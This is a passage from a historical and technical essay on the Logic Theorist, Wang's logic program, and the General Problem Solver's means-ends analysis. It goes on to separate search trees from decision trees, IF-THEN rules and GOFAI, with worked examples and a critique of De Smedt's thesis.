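The repaired program proved 40 of the 52 theorems, two more than the famous 38. Like the Johnniac version, it failed on 2.13 and 2.31. The results match more closely than one would expect from a listing that could be checked only by hand. The two runs are not strictly comparable, however, because Moews and Shrager stopped setting up new subproblems after 50 substitution attempts, while Newell, Shaw and Simon seem not to have stated their time and space limits.

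It is also unclear which earlier theorems the program could use in a proof. According to the 1958 paper, it stored each theorem as it proved it. Moews and Shrager, who followed the 1957 paper, let it use every earlier theorem, whether or not it had proved it. This choice affects how many theorems the program can prove, because under the more generous rule it can still use a theorem it failed to prove. For instance, the 12-minute proof of 2.45 relies on theorem 2.16, which the 1956 program could not prove.

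They also ran the 1963 version, which Stefferud (1963) prepared for teaching in *The Logic Theory Machine*. This version included a new method for replacing parts of expressions. It produced 33 correct proofs and two questionable ones. One questionable proof was of theorem 2.13, which the original methods could not prove. Stefferud's chaining rule treated other connectives as if they were "implies". The resulting step is sound for "or", so the proof is valid, but the same rule would give false results with "if and only if". Shrager's earlier run of this version had proved 16 of 23 theorems, with a much lower limit on effort and a different selection of problems.

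In May 1956 Newell and Simon predicted from the hand simulations that the program would prove the chapter's theorems. The recreation supports this prediction for about three quarters of the theorems it covered.

### Theorem 2.85

The program's best-known result is a shorter proof of theorem 2.85, "((p or q) implies (p or r)) implies (p or (q implies r))". This theorem is not one of the 38, because the 52 theorems end at 2.64. It is easy to check. If p is true, the right-hand side is true. If p is false, both sides reduce to "q implies r". Whitehead and Russell could not argue this way because they had to derive the theorem from their axioms. Pratt (2011) explained in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* that they took six rather obscure steps and relied on three earlier theorems. The program found a more direct proof under the same rules.

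Simon wrote to Russell on 9 September 1957 and enclosed two papers about the program, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 80426* (2011). The Japanese web page *プリンキピア・マテマティカ 対 コンピュータ* (Portal Site for Russellian in Japan) reprints part of Simon's letter and all of Russell's reply. Simon described a "beautifully simple proof" that the machine had found in less than five minutes, and wondered whether schoolboys should be told about it. Russell replied on 21 September that he was delighted by the machine's superiority to Whitehead and himself, and asked how anyone could expect boys to learn sums once they knew that machines did them better.

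Albert Lewis, who worked on the edition of Russell's papers, remarked in *Problem-Solving*, a review of Simon's autobiography, that Simon seemed not to notice the "sardonic touch" in Russell's replies. The line about schoolboys makes Lewis's reading persuasive, though Russell was answering a joke of Simon's. Later accounts often report Russell's delight as if he had simply been impressed.

A note on the new proof exists as a Carnegie Institute of Technology working paper dated 13 January 1958, with "L. T." as its first author. There are two explanations of why the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected it. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* repeats the first, that the journal was unwilling to print a paper that a machine had helped to write. The second is that the editor thought a new proof of an elementary theorem was not worth publishing. Pratt looked for the editor's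 actual reason but could not confirm either explanation.

The duller explanation seems more likely, because a logician could check theorem 2.85 in a few seconds with a truth table and would learn very little from a neater derivation of it from one particular set of axioms. The journal had not ignored the program, either. In September 1957 it published Andrzej Ehrenfeucht's review of the paper describing the 1956 version. He complained that the paper lacked precise definitions and compared it to "hieroglyphic writing". Pratt thought that the journal could have accepted the note for its historical importance, as the first case of a computer improving on a published proof. That is a good argument in hindsight. Whether finding the proof was creative depends on conditions that Newell, Shaw and Simon set out elsewhere.

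### Wang's chicken

In the summer of 1958, the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for the same part of logic on an IBM 704. Wang (1960) reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* that it proved the 52 theorems in less than five minutes, or less than half a minute excluding input and output. It proved all the propositional logic theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia*, about 220 of them, in 37 minutes. Calculation took less than three of those minutes, and input and output took the rest.

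| Theorem | Logic Theorist on the Johnniac | Wang's program on the IBM 704 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.45 | proved in 12 minutes | proved in about 3 seconds |
| 2.31 | gave up after 23 minutes | proved in about 6 seconds |

The IBM 704 was faster, but by far less than a factor of 240. Most of the difference came from Wang's method, which he took from work in logic by Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen. Each line of a proof has an arrow with expressions on either side, and means that if every expression on the left is true, at least one on the right is true. The program removes the leftmost connective in the line by a fixed rule, which leaves one or two simpler lines. When only single letters remain, the line is valid if some letter appears on both sides of the arrow.

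The proof of Theorem 2.45 takes three steps. The program begins with "not-(p or q)" on the left and "not-p" on the right. It removes the first "not" by moving "p or q" to the right, and the second by moving p to the left. Now p is on the left and "p or q" is on the right. The last rule splits "p or q" into p and q. The letter p is then on both sides, so the theorem holds.

Wang's method requires no choices. Every step removes a connective, so the process has to stop, and if the expression is not a theorem, the program ends with a counterexample. The Logic Theorist could report only that it had found no proof. Proofs by Wang's method can still become very long, since removing a connective may replace one line with two. Wang calculated that the complete proof for one expression containing thirteen uses of "if and only if" would have about 16,000 lines. The theorems of *Principia* need far shorter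 proofs.

Wang thought the comparison with the British Museum algorithm proved nothing. He wrote that it "seems hardly just" to argue for heuristics by picking "a particularly inefficient algorithm". He added that nobody needs a butcher's knife to kill a chicken, and that Newell, Shaw and Simon had failed to kill the chicken even with the knife. He also disliked the word "heuristic", which was supposed to mean the art of discovery but often seemed to mean only a method that might not work. He would have preferred "strategy".

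Newell, Shaw and Simon had partly anticipated this. They had rejected truth tables, the standard way to check an expression of this kind, because a truth table is not a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. Wang's program did print proofs, and he could not see why they should be less acceptable. He was right for someone who wants to know whether a theorem holds and why. But his program did not solve the Logic Theorist's problem, because it did not use the axioms of *Principia* and instead treated them as theorems to prove. Wang conceded that people would call the comparison unfair because the approaches were so different.

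Pratt thought that the two sides had different aims. Wang wanted a good way for anyone, human or machine, to find proofs, and was free to choose his own axioms and rules. Newell and Simon wanted to know how people might solve the problems that Whitehead and Russell had set themselves, so they had to use Whitehead and Russell's axioms. Simon made a similar point in a later passage that History of Information quotes, though he was not answering Wang there. He wrote that the exact task had mattered less than its suitability for showing that a computer could find solutions by searching with "humanoid heuristics".

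That is a fair account of the aim, but it does not justify everything Newell, Shaw and Simon had said. Their argument that nobody had specified a rival mechanism held for only a few months, until Wang wrote one. After that, their long time estimates for the British Museum algorithm showed only that heuristic search beats a bad exhaustive search, not that these theorems required heuristic search.

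Wang's three-minute result also covered only propositional logic, for which a good algorithm exists. The next part of *Principia* deals with "all" and "some", and his program for it proved about 85 per cent of more than 150 theorems in roughly an hour. For logic of this kind in general, a systematic search may run forever when no proof exists. Wang expected strategies to be useful there and in number theory, and noted that people often find the right combination without examining all the earlier ones. Unlike the Logic Theorist, which built on earlier theorems, his program began every proof from scratch, and he doubted that a machine could do advanced mathematics that way.

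He also tried to get a machine to choose worthwhile theorems. It formed and tested about 14,000 expressions an hour, discarded the theorems that simple rules marked as trivial, and kept about a thousand. So many of these were dull that he did not try to analyse them.

Neither side's timings are evidence for or against the psychological theory. A student who has only the five axioms and the rules of inference faces the same problem as the Logic Theorist, and may approach it the same way even if Wang's method is hundreds of times faster. Pratt suggested that critics should ask instead whether people reason by heuristics at all and, if so, whether their heuristics have much in common with the program's. Answering the second question required watching someone work on a proof step by step.

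## How the General Problem Solver chose its steps

Newell and Simon found the method of means-ends analysis in a record of one person thinking aloud. The solver compares the present state with the goal, picks out a difference, and chooses an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator can't be applied to the present state, the solver treats that as a subproblem and works on it in the same way.

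Newell and Simon's everyday example was a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference between the parent's situation and the goal is distance, which a car can change, but the car needs a new battery to start. A repair shop has batteries, but nobody there knows that the parent needs one, so the parent telephones. The call doesn't itself move the child, and it makes sense only as the last of these steps.

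The Logic Theorist worked backward from a theorem and chose stored theorems that resembled it. The General Problem Solver, or GPS, started with both the initial situation and the goal, and worked to reduce the differences between them. Newell and Simon outlined the design in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (December 1958), and Newell supplied the detail in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (1963). By then the program had become too big for the Johnniac computer and ran on larger IBM machines.

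### Three kinds of goal

GPS worked on three kinds of goal, with a method for each:

1. To transform A into B, compare them. If they are identical, stop. Otherwise, set the goal of reducing the difference between them. If that produces a new object, A′, set the goal of transforming A′ into B.
2. To reduce a difference between A and B, choose an operator that affects differences of that kind and set the goal of applying it to A. If that fails, choose another operator.
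3. To apply an operator to A, compare A with the form the operator requires. If A fits, carry out the operation. Otherwise, set the goal of reducing the difference between A and the required form, then try the operator on the result.

The procedure is recursive, because achieving one goal can require setting up another of the same kind. Anderson (1993) describes an operator by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. The second method above chooses an operator for the changes it makes, and the third deals with the conditions it requires. A solver can therefore choose a useful operator before those conditions are met.

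This procedure could set up subgoals forever, so GPS limited total effort and the depth of subgoals. It also checked whether a new goal or expression duplicated an earlier one.

### Differences and the rules that change them

For the second method, GPS needed to connect each kind of difference with the operators that could affect it. A person supplied these connections in advance, in what Newell called the table of connections. The logic version used twelve rules from experiments by the sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore. Unlike the axioms of *Principia*, they were mostly instructions for rewriting one expression as another. A few of the connections were:

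| Difference | Rule | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in the wrong order | 1 | turns "A and B" into "B and A", or "A or B" into "B or A" |
| Parts grouped wrongly | 4 | turns "A or (B or C)" into "(A or B) or C" |
| Wrong connective | 5 | turns "A or B" into "not-(not-A and not-B)" |
| Wrong connective | 6 | turns "A implies B" into "not-A or B" |
| Unwanted letters | 8 | turns "A and B" into A alone, or B alone |

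The person also ranked the differences by difficulty. In the logic version, GPS treated a difference in a whole expression as harder than one in a part of it. GPS used the ranking to judge subgoals, and could reject one if it involved a difference no easier than the one it was supposed to help remove. This is sensible because a chain of ever easier subgoals has to end, but it depends on the person having ranked the differences well.

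### A logic problem in ten goals

The problem is to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". Newell followed GPS through it in detail.

Goal 1 is to transform the first expression into the second. GPS compares them from the top down. Both join two parts with "and" and contain P, Q and R once each, but R is on the left in the first and on the right in the second. Goal 2 is to reduce this difference in position. The table of connections leads to rule 1, which has one form for "or" and one for "and". GPS rejects the "or" form because the first expression's main connective is "and", and accepts the "and" form. Goal 3 is to apply that form. Matching "A and B" to the first expression makes A stand for R and B for "not-P implies Q", so swapping them gives "(not-P implies Q) and R". This achieves goals 3 and 2.

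Goal 4 is to transform this new expression into the target. The two now agree at the top level, so GPS compares their left-hand parts and finds "implies" where the target has "or". Goal 5 is to change the connective. GPS accepts this goal because it ranks a wrong connective in one part as easier to fix than a wrong order in the whole expression. Goal 6 is to apply rule 6 to the left-hand part. Here A stands for not-P, so "not-A or Q" becomes "not-not-P or Q". The two negations cancel, leaving "(P or Q) and R".

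Goal 7 is to transform that into the target. The only remaining difference is the order of P and Q. Goal 8 is to reduce this difference, and goal 9 is to apply the "or" form of rule 1, which gives "(Q or P) and R". Goal 10 is to transform the result into the target, but the two are already identical. Success at goal 10 completes goals 7, 4 and 1.

Every operator in this run worked at once. The web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* gives a longer trace of the same problem, from Newell and Simon's 1972 book, that includes a false start. To change the connective, GPS first tries a form of rule 5 that requires an "or", but the expression has an "implies". GPS would have to change the connective before it could apply the rule, which could lead to a loop. The ranking prevents this because GPS rejects the new subgoal as no easier than the goal above it. GPS then tries rule 6.

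### The program beside a student

A protocol here is a word-for-word record of what a person says while working on a problem. The experimenter asks the subject to voice thoughts as they come, not to explain how thinking works. The best-known comparison involved an engineering student at an American college. The twelve rules were on a blackboard in front of him, and nobody had told him that the strings of symbols were logic. He had to turn "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" into "not-(not-Q and P)".

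Newell and Simon set the opening of his protocol beside a GPS trace in *GPS, A Program that Simulates Human Thought* (1961). Much of it turns on rule 7, which can pull out a part that two "or" expressions share:

| The student | GPS |
|---|---|
| considered keeping one half of the expression by rule 8, but saw that he would lose P or Q | tried rule 8 on each half and rejected the results, because P or Q was missing |
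| used rule 6 on both halves together, hoping to use rule 7 next | set the goal of applying rule 7, then used rule 6 on the left half and afterwards on the right |
| noticed that one R needed a "not" | found the same difference |
| decided that he should have changed only the left half, and went back | used rule 6 in reverse to restore the right half |
| saw that the remaining "implies" blocked rule 7, and said he was lost | met the same obstacle and ran out of things to try |

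The agreement between GPS and the student is impressive because it includes the mistakes. Any competent logic program would produce the right answer, but very few would also evaluate rule 8, reject it for the student's reason, and get stuck where he did. GPS also differed from the student in two important ways. It dealt with the two halves of the expression separately, while he treated them as a pair. He also looked back and judged that one step had been unnecessary, whereas GPS reached the same expression by undoing that step as if it were making a new move.

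The river puzzle exposed a different mismatch. Newell reported that people working on it often forgot the positions they had passed through, remembering only the starting position, the present one and the one just before it. They moved objects across a picture of a river, so each move erased the previous position, whereas in the logic task earlier results stayed on the blackboard. Newell imitated this forgetting with a special top-level routine for GPS that treated only the latest position as the current situation.

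He also allowed for incomplete checking. For instance, subjects tended to check the left bank and the bank the boat was heading for. When the boat was going left, these were the same bank, so a subject could miss a missionary in danger on the right bank.

These changes made GPS a better model of the people in the experiment, but they also made the fit weaker evidence. Several of its routines for comparing expressions also came from attempts to fit different protocols. This was deliberate, and Simon and Newell described a research strategy in which the psychologist compares a program with a person, then modifies the program to bring the two closer. Adjusting a program until it reproduces a record shows that the proposed processes could have produced that record. A stricter test is whether the unchanged program predicts what the same person does on the next problem.

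Newell and Simon eventually turned the comparison into a systematic method, which Ohlsson sets out in four steps. The psychologist works out which states and operators the subject is using, translates the protocol into a path through them, infers the heuristics that would select each move, and runs those heuristics as a program. In later versions of the theory, the heuristics were production rules of the form "if this condition holds, do this". Each step of the method leaves room for judgement. People don't say everything they think, so the psychologist has to fill gaps, and more than one rule may explain the same choice.

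A close match supports a claim about the order of a person's steps, at the level of detail found in their speech. It provides little evidence about how the brain carries out each step, and the old objection that a different program could produce the same trace still applies. One student is also a narrow basis for a theory of human thinking. More protocols would help, but Ohlsson argues that the method had no systematic way of combining them, and considers this one reason why psychologists gave it up. The student's protocol does establish that people sometimes use means-ends analysis, in enough detail to rule out many other accounts of what he was doing.

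### How general was it?

GPS was called "General" partly because its core contained methods for handling goals but no facts about any particular subject. Separate parts, which Newell called task environments, each held the facts for one kind of problem. In the 1963 version, only two task environments were complete, one for logic and one for the river puzzle. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic environment 2,100 and the river puzzle environment 900.

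Newell listed what a person would have to add to GPS for a third task, trigonometric identities. The list included the operators, the differences, their ranking, the table of connections, and routines for reading, comparing and printing expressions. One operator, which simplified algebra by rules such as "x times 1 is x", had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version. There were also awkward choices, such as whether to treat the minus sign as joining two terms or as belonging to a single term, since each requires different operators. Newell admitted that adding a task "still requires an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works". Trigonometry was an easy case, which he had chosen because it resembled logic.

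George Ernst tested the claim to generality in his doctoral research at Carnegie. In *GPS* (1969), the book that grew out of his 1966 thesis, he and Newell reported on a revised program that worked on eleven kinds of task:

- the missionaries and cannibals
- a father and two sons crossing a river
- the Tower of Hanoi
- a monkey trying to reach some bananas
- measuring water with jugs
- turning over three coins
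- symbolic integration
- proofs in predicate logic, the logic of "all" and "some"
- parsing a sentence
- continuing a series of letters
- the seven bridges of Königsberg

The last task is to find a walk that crosses each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler had shown in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists, so GPS could only search for one and fail.

For each task, a person still had to specify the starting situation, the goal, the operators and the conditions for using them, the differences and their ranking, and the table of connections. How to describe a task was itself a research problem, which Ernst and Newell addressed in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967), two years before the book. Critics later objected that the person who chose the description had done much of the thinking.

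Eleven such different tasks are good evidence that means-ends analysis was useful beyond logic, but weaker evidence that GPS had a general ability to solve problems. Ernst and Newell wanted breadth, so GPS attempted only a few problems of each kind, most of them easy for a specialized program. James Slagle's integration program, for example, had solved 84 of 86 problems in 1961. Ohlsson concludes that Newell and Simon's wider search for general problem-solving strategies failed. That seems fair if a general strategy is supposed to solve problems with little task-specific help. GPS could reuse the same short procedure across tasks, but only after someone had specified which differences mattered.

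### When the way forward leads back

A method that reduces differences can work even when the solver has to move away from the goal, as the Tower of Hanoi shows. Suppose the solver has to move three discs from the left peg to the right peg. The ranking counts a misplaced larger disc as a harder difference than a misplaced smaller one.

The hardest difference is therefore the position of the large disc. It can move to the right peg only if nothing is on top of it and the right peg is empty. The medium disc is in the way and has to go to the middle peg, but the small disc is on top of it. So the solver moves the small disc to the right peg and the medium disc to the middle peg. The small disc now blocks the right peg, so the solver moves it onto the medium disc.

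That third move takes the only disc off the goal peg, where it finally belongs, so someone who judged moves only by the number of discs on that peg might refuse to make it. Under means-ends analysis, the move is worth making because it removes an obstacle to a more important one. The ranking works here because a small disc can move without disturbing any larger disc that is in place. Ernst's *Sufficient Conditions for the Success of GPS* (1969) gives conditions under which GPS is sure to succeed, and they depend on an order of this sort among the differences.

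The river puzzle has no such order. The obvious differences are the people still on the left bank and the position of the boat. Since somebody has to row the boat back, removing one difference always makes the other worse. This does little harm while a single person can row back. At the sixth crossing it causes real trouble. One missionary and one cannibal are on the left, the other four people are on the right with the boat, and there are five possible boatloads:

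| In the boat going back | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| one missionary | 2 missionaries, 1 cannibal | 1 missionary, 2 cannibals | unsafe on the right |
| one cannibal | 1 missionary, 2 cannibals | 2 missionaries, 1 cannibal | unsafe on the left |
| two missionaries | 3 missionaries, 1 cannibal | 2 cannibals | safe, but undoes the fifth crossing |
| two cannibals | 1 missionary, 3 cannibals | 2 missionaries | unsafe on the left |
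| one of each | 2 missionaries, 2 cannibals | 1 missionary, 1 cannibal | safe and new |

The right move is to send two people back, because sending back either a missionary or a cannibal alone is fatal. A solver who wants to lose as little ground as possible will send only one. Sending two leaves as many people on the left as there were after the fourth crossing, so a count of the people still to move shows no progress over the last two crossings. But the mixture has improved. With two missionaries and two cannibals on the left, both missionaries can cross next without leaving anyone in danger.

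GPS can get past this point because it can try other boatloads when one fails and can reject a position it has already reached. But it is then relying on ordinary trial and error, because the differences don't help it choose the right move. People can also miss the danger in sending back one missionary. The move looks harmless on the left bank, but the danger is on the right bank, and a subject who checks only the left bank and the boat's destination will not see it.

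## Search trees, decision trees and IF-THEN-ELSE rules

The Logic Theorist and GPS both built a tree of possibilities as they worked. De Smedt wrote *Modeling Creativity* (2013), a University of Antwerp doctoral thesis about software that produces pictures, poems and ideas, mainly for artists. He briefly describes Newell, Shaw and Simon's work as search in a state space and summarizes their conditions for creativity. He says the first programs of this kind handled a problem by working through branching IF-THEN-ELSE statements, which he equates with a decision tree, and that this approach is also called GOFAI, short for "good old-fashioned AI".

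Search trees, decision trees and IF-THEN-ELSE rules are related but distinct. A search program contains IF-THEN-ELSE statements and produces a tree, but the statements are not the branches of that tree. GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI") is a whole approach to AI, and most of its programs were not decision trees.

### Four structures in one small task

Suppose the task is to turn 2 into 10, and the only permitted steps are doubling and adding 3. The solution is to add 3, which gives 5, and then double it.

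A conditional statement makes a program's next step depend on a test. A program for this task might contain the line "if the number is 10, stop; otherwise, keep going". Nearly all programs, including payroll software, contain such lines, so finding them reveals very little about how a program solves problems.

A decision tree is a fixed structure of questions, written or learned in advance, in which each answer selects the next branch until a branch ends in an outcome. For this task, it might run: "Is the starting number 2? If so, add 3, then double. If not, is it 4? If so, add 3 twice. If not, is it 5? If so, double. Otherwise, give up." Whoever wrote this had already solved the task for 2, 4 and 5 but left out 1, so anyone who starts from 1 gets no answer.

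A search tree grows while the solver explores. From 2, doubling leads to 4 and adding 3 leads to 5. From 4, the same two steps lead to 8 and 7, and from 5 doubling leads to 10, where the search stops. The program started with only 2, 10 and the two steps, and it produced the other numbers itself. If it starts from 1 instead, the same program grows a different tree and finds that doubling, adding 3 and doubling again gives 10.

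The two trees also differ at their forks. In a decision tree, the answer to a question determines the branch, so each run follows a single path. At a fork in a search tree, the solver doesn't yet know which branch to take and may have to explore both.

A production rule has the form "if this condition holds, do this", and applies whenever its condition is met. Three such rules are enough here. The program uses the first one that applies, then goes back to the top of the list:

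1. If the number is 10, stop.
2. If the number is 5, double it.
3. If the number is less than 10, add 3.

From 2, rule 3 gives 5, rule 2 gives 10, and rule 1 stops the program. The same rules also get from 1 to 10, through 4 and 7, although none of them mentions 1. They involve no search, because the program never tries an alternative. This makes them quick but unreliable. If the target is 11 and rule 2 doubles a number only if it is half the target, the rules go from 1 to 4, 7, 10 and then 13, which is too far, while a search finds the path 1, 4, 8, 11.

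| Structure | Example | Fixed before the run | Produced during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional statement | "if the number is 10, stop; otherwise, keep going" | the test and both actions | a choice of one action |
| Decision tree | "is it 2? If so, add 3, then double" | every question and every outcome | a path to one stored outcome |
| Search tree | 2 leads to 4 and 5, and 5 leads to 10 | the start, the target and the two steps | all the numbers in between |
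| Production rules | "if the number is 5, double it" | the rules and their order | a series of changing numbers |

### Where De Smedt is right

The Logic Theorist tried its four methods in a fixed order and moved on only when one had failed. This procedure is easy to write as a chain of conditionals, in which the program stops if substitution works, otherwise tries detachment, and so on. In some variants the order depended on a hint from the experimenter, but it was still settled before the search began.

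Newell and colleagues described two hierarchies in the program, and De Smedt's description fits one of them, the division of the work into routines, quite well. Each method used smaller routines, such as the similarity test and the matching routine, and some of these consisted of even smaller ones. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote all the routines in advance, and a diagram of them would be a fixed branching structure.

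The later programs come even closer to IF-THEN rules. By 1970 Simon and Newell were interested in production systems, in which every routine consists of a condition and an action. In the purest kind, the programmer lists the rules and the program checks them in order. Simon and Newell liked this design because it suggested how a complicated skill could develop in small steps. Disabling one subroutine of an ordinary large program will probably stop it from doing anything useful, but a production system can gain rules one at a time. A chess player who learns to notice a passed pawn, one that no enemy pawn can stop, might acquire a single new rule whose condition is the presence of such a pawn.

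Simon and Newell noticed that productions resemble the associationists' links between stimulus and response. They saw the main difference as being that a production links an action to a test of what the solver currently knows, not to the stimulus itself. They also described the rules as independent of one another's structure. Each rule can be written independently, but its effect can still depend on its place in the order. If rules 2 and 3 in the number task change places, the program goes from 5 to 8 to 11 and misses the answer. An ordered list of productions is therefore close to a chain of IF-THEN-ELSE statements. It differs from a decision tree because the program returns to the list repeatedly, after its own actions have changed the situation.

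EPAM, an early program by Simon's student Edward Feigenbaum, did sort things with a tree of tests. It modelled how people memorise nonsense syllables, and identified a syllable by testing its letters one after another. The tree was not complete in advance, because EPAM added a new test when it confused two syllables.

### A tree that nobody wrote

The other hierarchy in the Logic Theorist was the network of subproblems that detachment and chaining created. Newell and colleagues thought it important because it "grows in response to the problem-solving process itself", and they saw in it some of the flexibility of human thought. For example, while searching for a proof of "p implies p", the program altered an axiom and arrived at the hopeless subproblem "prove p", which the programmers had not listed in advance. With other theorems in memory, the same methods would have produced a different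 tree.

These trees were fairly small. According to Simon and Newell, the program typically searched about 50 branches for its more difficult proofs. They said that finding the same proofs by brute force would have meant examining 10 raised to a power of hundreds or thousands of possibilities. They gave no calculation for this figure, which is vastly larger than the 1957 guess of a hundred million proofs. The figure of 50 is more useful because it describes what the program did. A tree of 50 branches is easy to draw after the search, but drawing it beforehand would require knowing which subproblems would arise.

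The two kinds of tree may have been confused because a finished search tree and a decision tree look much the same on paper. De Smedt illustrates his account with a state space for a cat and a decision tree drawn over it. Elsewhere in the thesis he comes closer to the original idea, describing the mind as a map of linked concepts that thinkers cannot see as a whole but can explore along its paths. His program PERCEPTION stores about 9,000 relations between 4,000 everyday concepts and searches among them for analogies. He calls this the GOFAI approach combined with a technique from neural networks. PERCEPTION is not a decision tree, so he uses the term GOFAI more broadly than his definition allows.

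### Outcomes that nobody listed

The difference matters for creativity because a decision tree can return only the outcomes stored in it. A tree with twenty yes-or-no questions in a row can hold 1,048,576 outcomes, enough to surprise a user. But each outcome must come from the tree's author or from the examples used to build it. The two steps in the number task also yield 1,048,576 different sequences of twenty steps, and nobody has to store them.

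The Logic Theorist had even more freedom. An expression it made by substitution usually contained letters open to further substitution, so expressions had no maximum length. Newell and colleagues wrote that the number of proofs the program could construct in this way was "limited only by its patience". Its shorter proof of theorem 2.85 was not in *Principia*, and the programmers had not supplied it. A decision tree could have produced that proof only if somebody had first discovered it and put it in.

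However, a program can easily produce something that nobody listed. De Smedt's program FLOWEREWOLF writes poems with the help of WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. Given the noun "soul", it picked the related word "poltergeist" and took its definition, which describes a ghost that announces itself by rapping. It then replaced "ghost" with "specter" and added a random adjective with the same opening sound, giving "specular specter". "Specular" means "like a mirror", which suits a soul, but De Smedt calls this a coincidence, and the program might just as easily have written "immaterial cavalier classifier".

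Neither phrase was stored in advance, and the program could not evaluate which was better. The Logic Theorist could at least check whether it had found a proof, but not whether the proof was interesting. With a generator, the objection that a program can't be creative because its author had already written down everything it could produce no longer applies, but the new products may still not be worth having. A generator is also limited in what it can produce. The Logic Theorist, for example, could write only expressions of propositional logic.

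### What Haugeland meant by GOFAI

The philosopher John Haugeland coined the term "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence" in his book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he explained that the term referred to the first serious attempt to build machines with the general, flexible intelligence of ordinary people. Its basic idea was that intelligence requires a great deal of knowledge about the world and an ability to reason with that knowledge.

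Haugeland thought that the approach became possible when researchers realised that computers could do more than arithmetic. A computer can carry out any operations on symbols if somebody specifies the symbols, the operations and the conditions for performing them. Formal logic already treated reasoning as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules, so it seemed plausible to treat the rest of thinking the same way. IF-THEN rules are one way to specify the conditions, but this account does not require a decision tree.

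The approach dominated AI and much of psychology for about a quarter of a century. By the mid-1980s many younger researchers were turning to connectionism, which uses networks of simple units and adjusts the connections between them. Nearly thirty years after the Logic Theorist, Haugeland called the older approach "old-fashioned" because its dominance was fading.

Haugeland's own definition of GOFAI was narrower than the one most people use now. John McCarthy's *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987) collects passages from the book. In one, Haugeland wrote that GOFAI, as a branch of the study of the mind, rests on Thomas Hobbes's idea that reasoning is computation. He stressed that this is a claim about the world and could be false. In another, he set aside expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to practical tasks, because their makers did not claim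 to be developing psychological principles. Expert systems often consisted of hundreds of IF-THEN rules, so Haugeland excluded the programs that best match De Smedt's description.

McCarthy thought this was a mistake. He saw AI as a branch of computer science that studies how a machine can achieve goals when information and computing power are limited. It needed only the assumption that computation can produce intelligent behaviour. He left the question of whether people think by computation to psychologists and physiologists, and suggested that hormones might influence human decisions in ways that are not digital.

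Not all early AI was GOFAI. The Logic Theorist and GPS count as GOFAI in either sense, because they manipulated explicit symbols and Newell, Shaw and Simon offered them as theories of thought. Wang's logic program counts only in the broader sense, because he made no claim about how people reason. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a neural network from the late 1950s, doesn't count in either. Arthur Samuel's checkers program fits only partly, because it searched through possible moves but judged positions by a numerical formula and learned its weights partly by replaying games between masters.

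### The physical symbol system hypothesis

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) contains the best-known statement of the theory behind such programs. It defines a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into expressions, and that has processes to create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also designate one of the system's own processes, which the system can then carry out.

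They hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. By general intelligence they meant behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, with about the same scope as human behaviour. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim, like the germ theory of disease, and accepted that it might be wrong.

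A decision tree does not meet Newell and Simon's definition, which requires a system to be able to create any expression, modify it in arbitrary ways, and hold an "essentially unbounded" number of expressions. A decision tree only selects among outcomes it already contains.

They also discussed Alan Turing's abstract computer, which has a small, fixed set of control states and an unlimited tape for data. Similarly, the Logic Theorist's instructions, including all their conditionals, stayed the same during an ordinary search, while its stock of expressions and subproblems grew. De Smedt's summary describes the instructions but omits the growing memory, which held the search tree.

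The hypothesis has content only if "symbol" is defined fairly strictly. The web article *Physical symbol system* reports an objection from the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau that if every 0 and 1 in a computer counts as a symbol, the hypothesis means only that intelligence can be digitised. Hardly anyone who believes that the mind is physical would deny that symbol systems in this broad sense are sufficient for intelligence. The claim of necessity also depends on the definition, because a neural network running on a digital computer is a counterexample only if its numbers do not count as symbols.

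### Unfolding a program into a table

De Smedt's description has a clever defence. A real computer has a finite memory, so it can receive only finitely many different inputs. As Newell and colleagues put it, the program and the task together uniquely determine what the machine does. In principle, somebody could therefore list every input with its output, then turn the list into a decision tree whose questions identify the input one symbol at a time. On this argument, the Logic Theorist was equivalent to a decision tree.

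This is mathematically correct, and it is practical for very small problems. Simon and Newell put the basic space of noughts and crosses at 9!, or 362,880, the number of orders in which players could fill the nine squares. A programmer can store a good reply to every position in that game.

The Logic Theorist ran on the Johnniac, whose fast memory and magnetic drums together held 13,312 words of 40 bits each, or 532,480 bits. The number of possible states of this memory has about 160,000 digits. Even a table for a single theorem would be enormous, because the result depended on which other theorems the program had in memory. For the last of the 52 theorems, an experimenter could include or leave out each of the 51 before it, so the table would need 2^51 entries, more than two quadrillion.

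Somebody would also have to do the searching beforehand to fill in the table. Newell and colleagues wrote the program and knew exactly what was in its memory at the start, yet they said that the only way to predict its behaviour in detail was to work through its steps by hand. Whoever writes the table would have to do the same for every entry, or find the proofs by some other method.

The defence also applies to every program on a finite digital computer, including neural networks, which De Smedt contrasts with GOFAI. If the Logic Theorist is a decision tree because it can be unfolded into one, then so is a neural network, and the contrast disappears.

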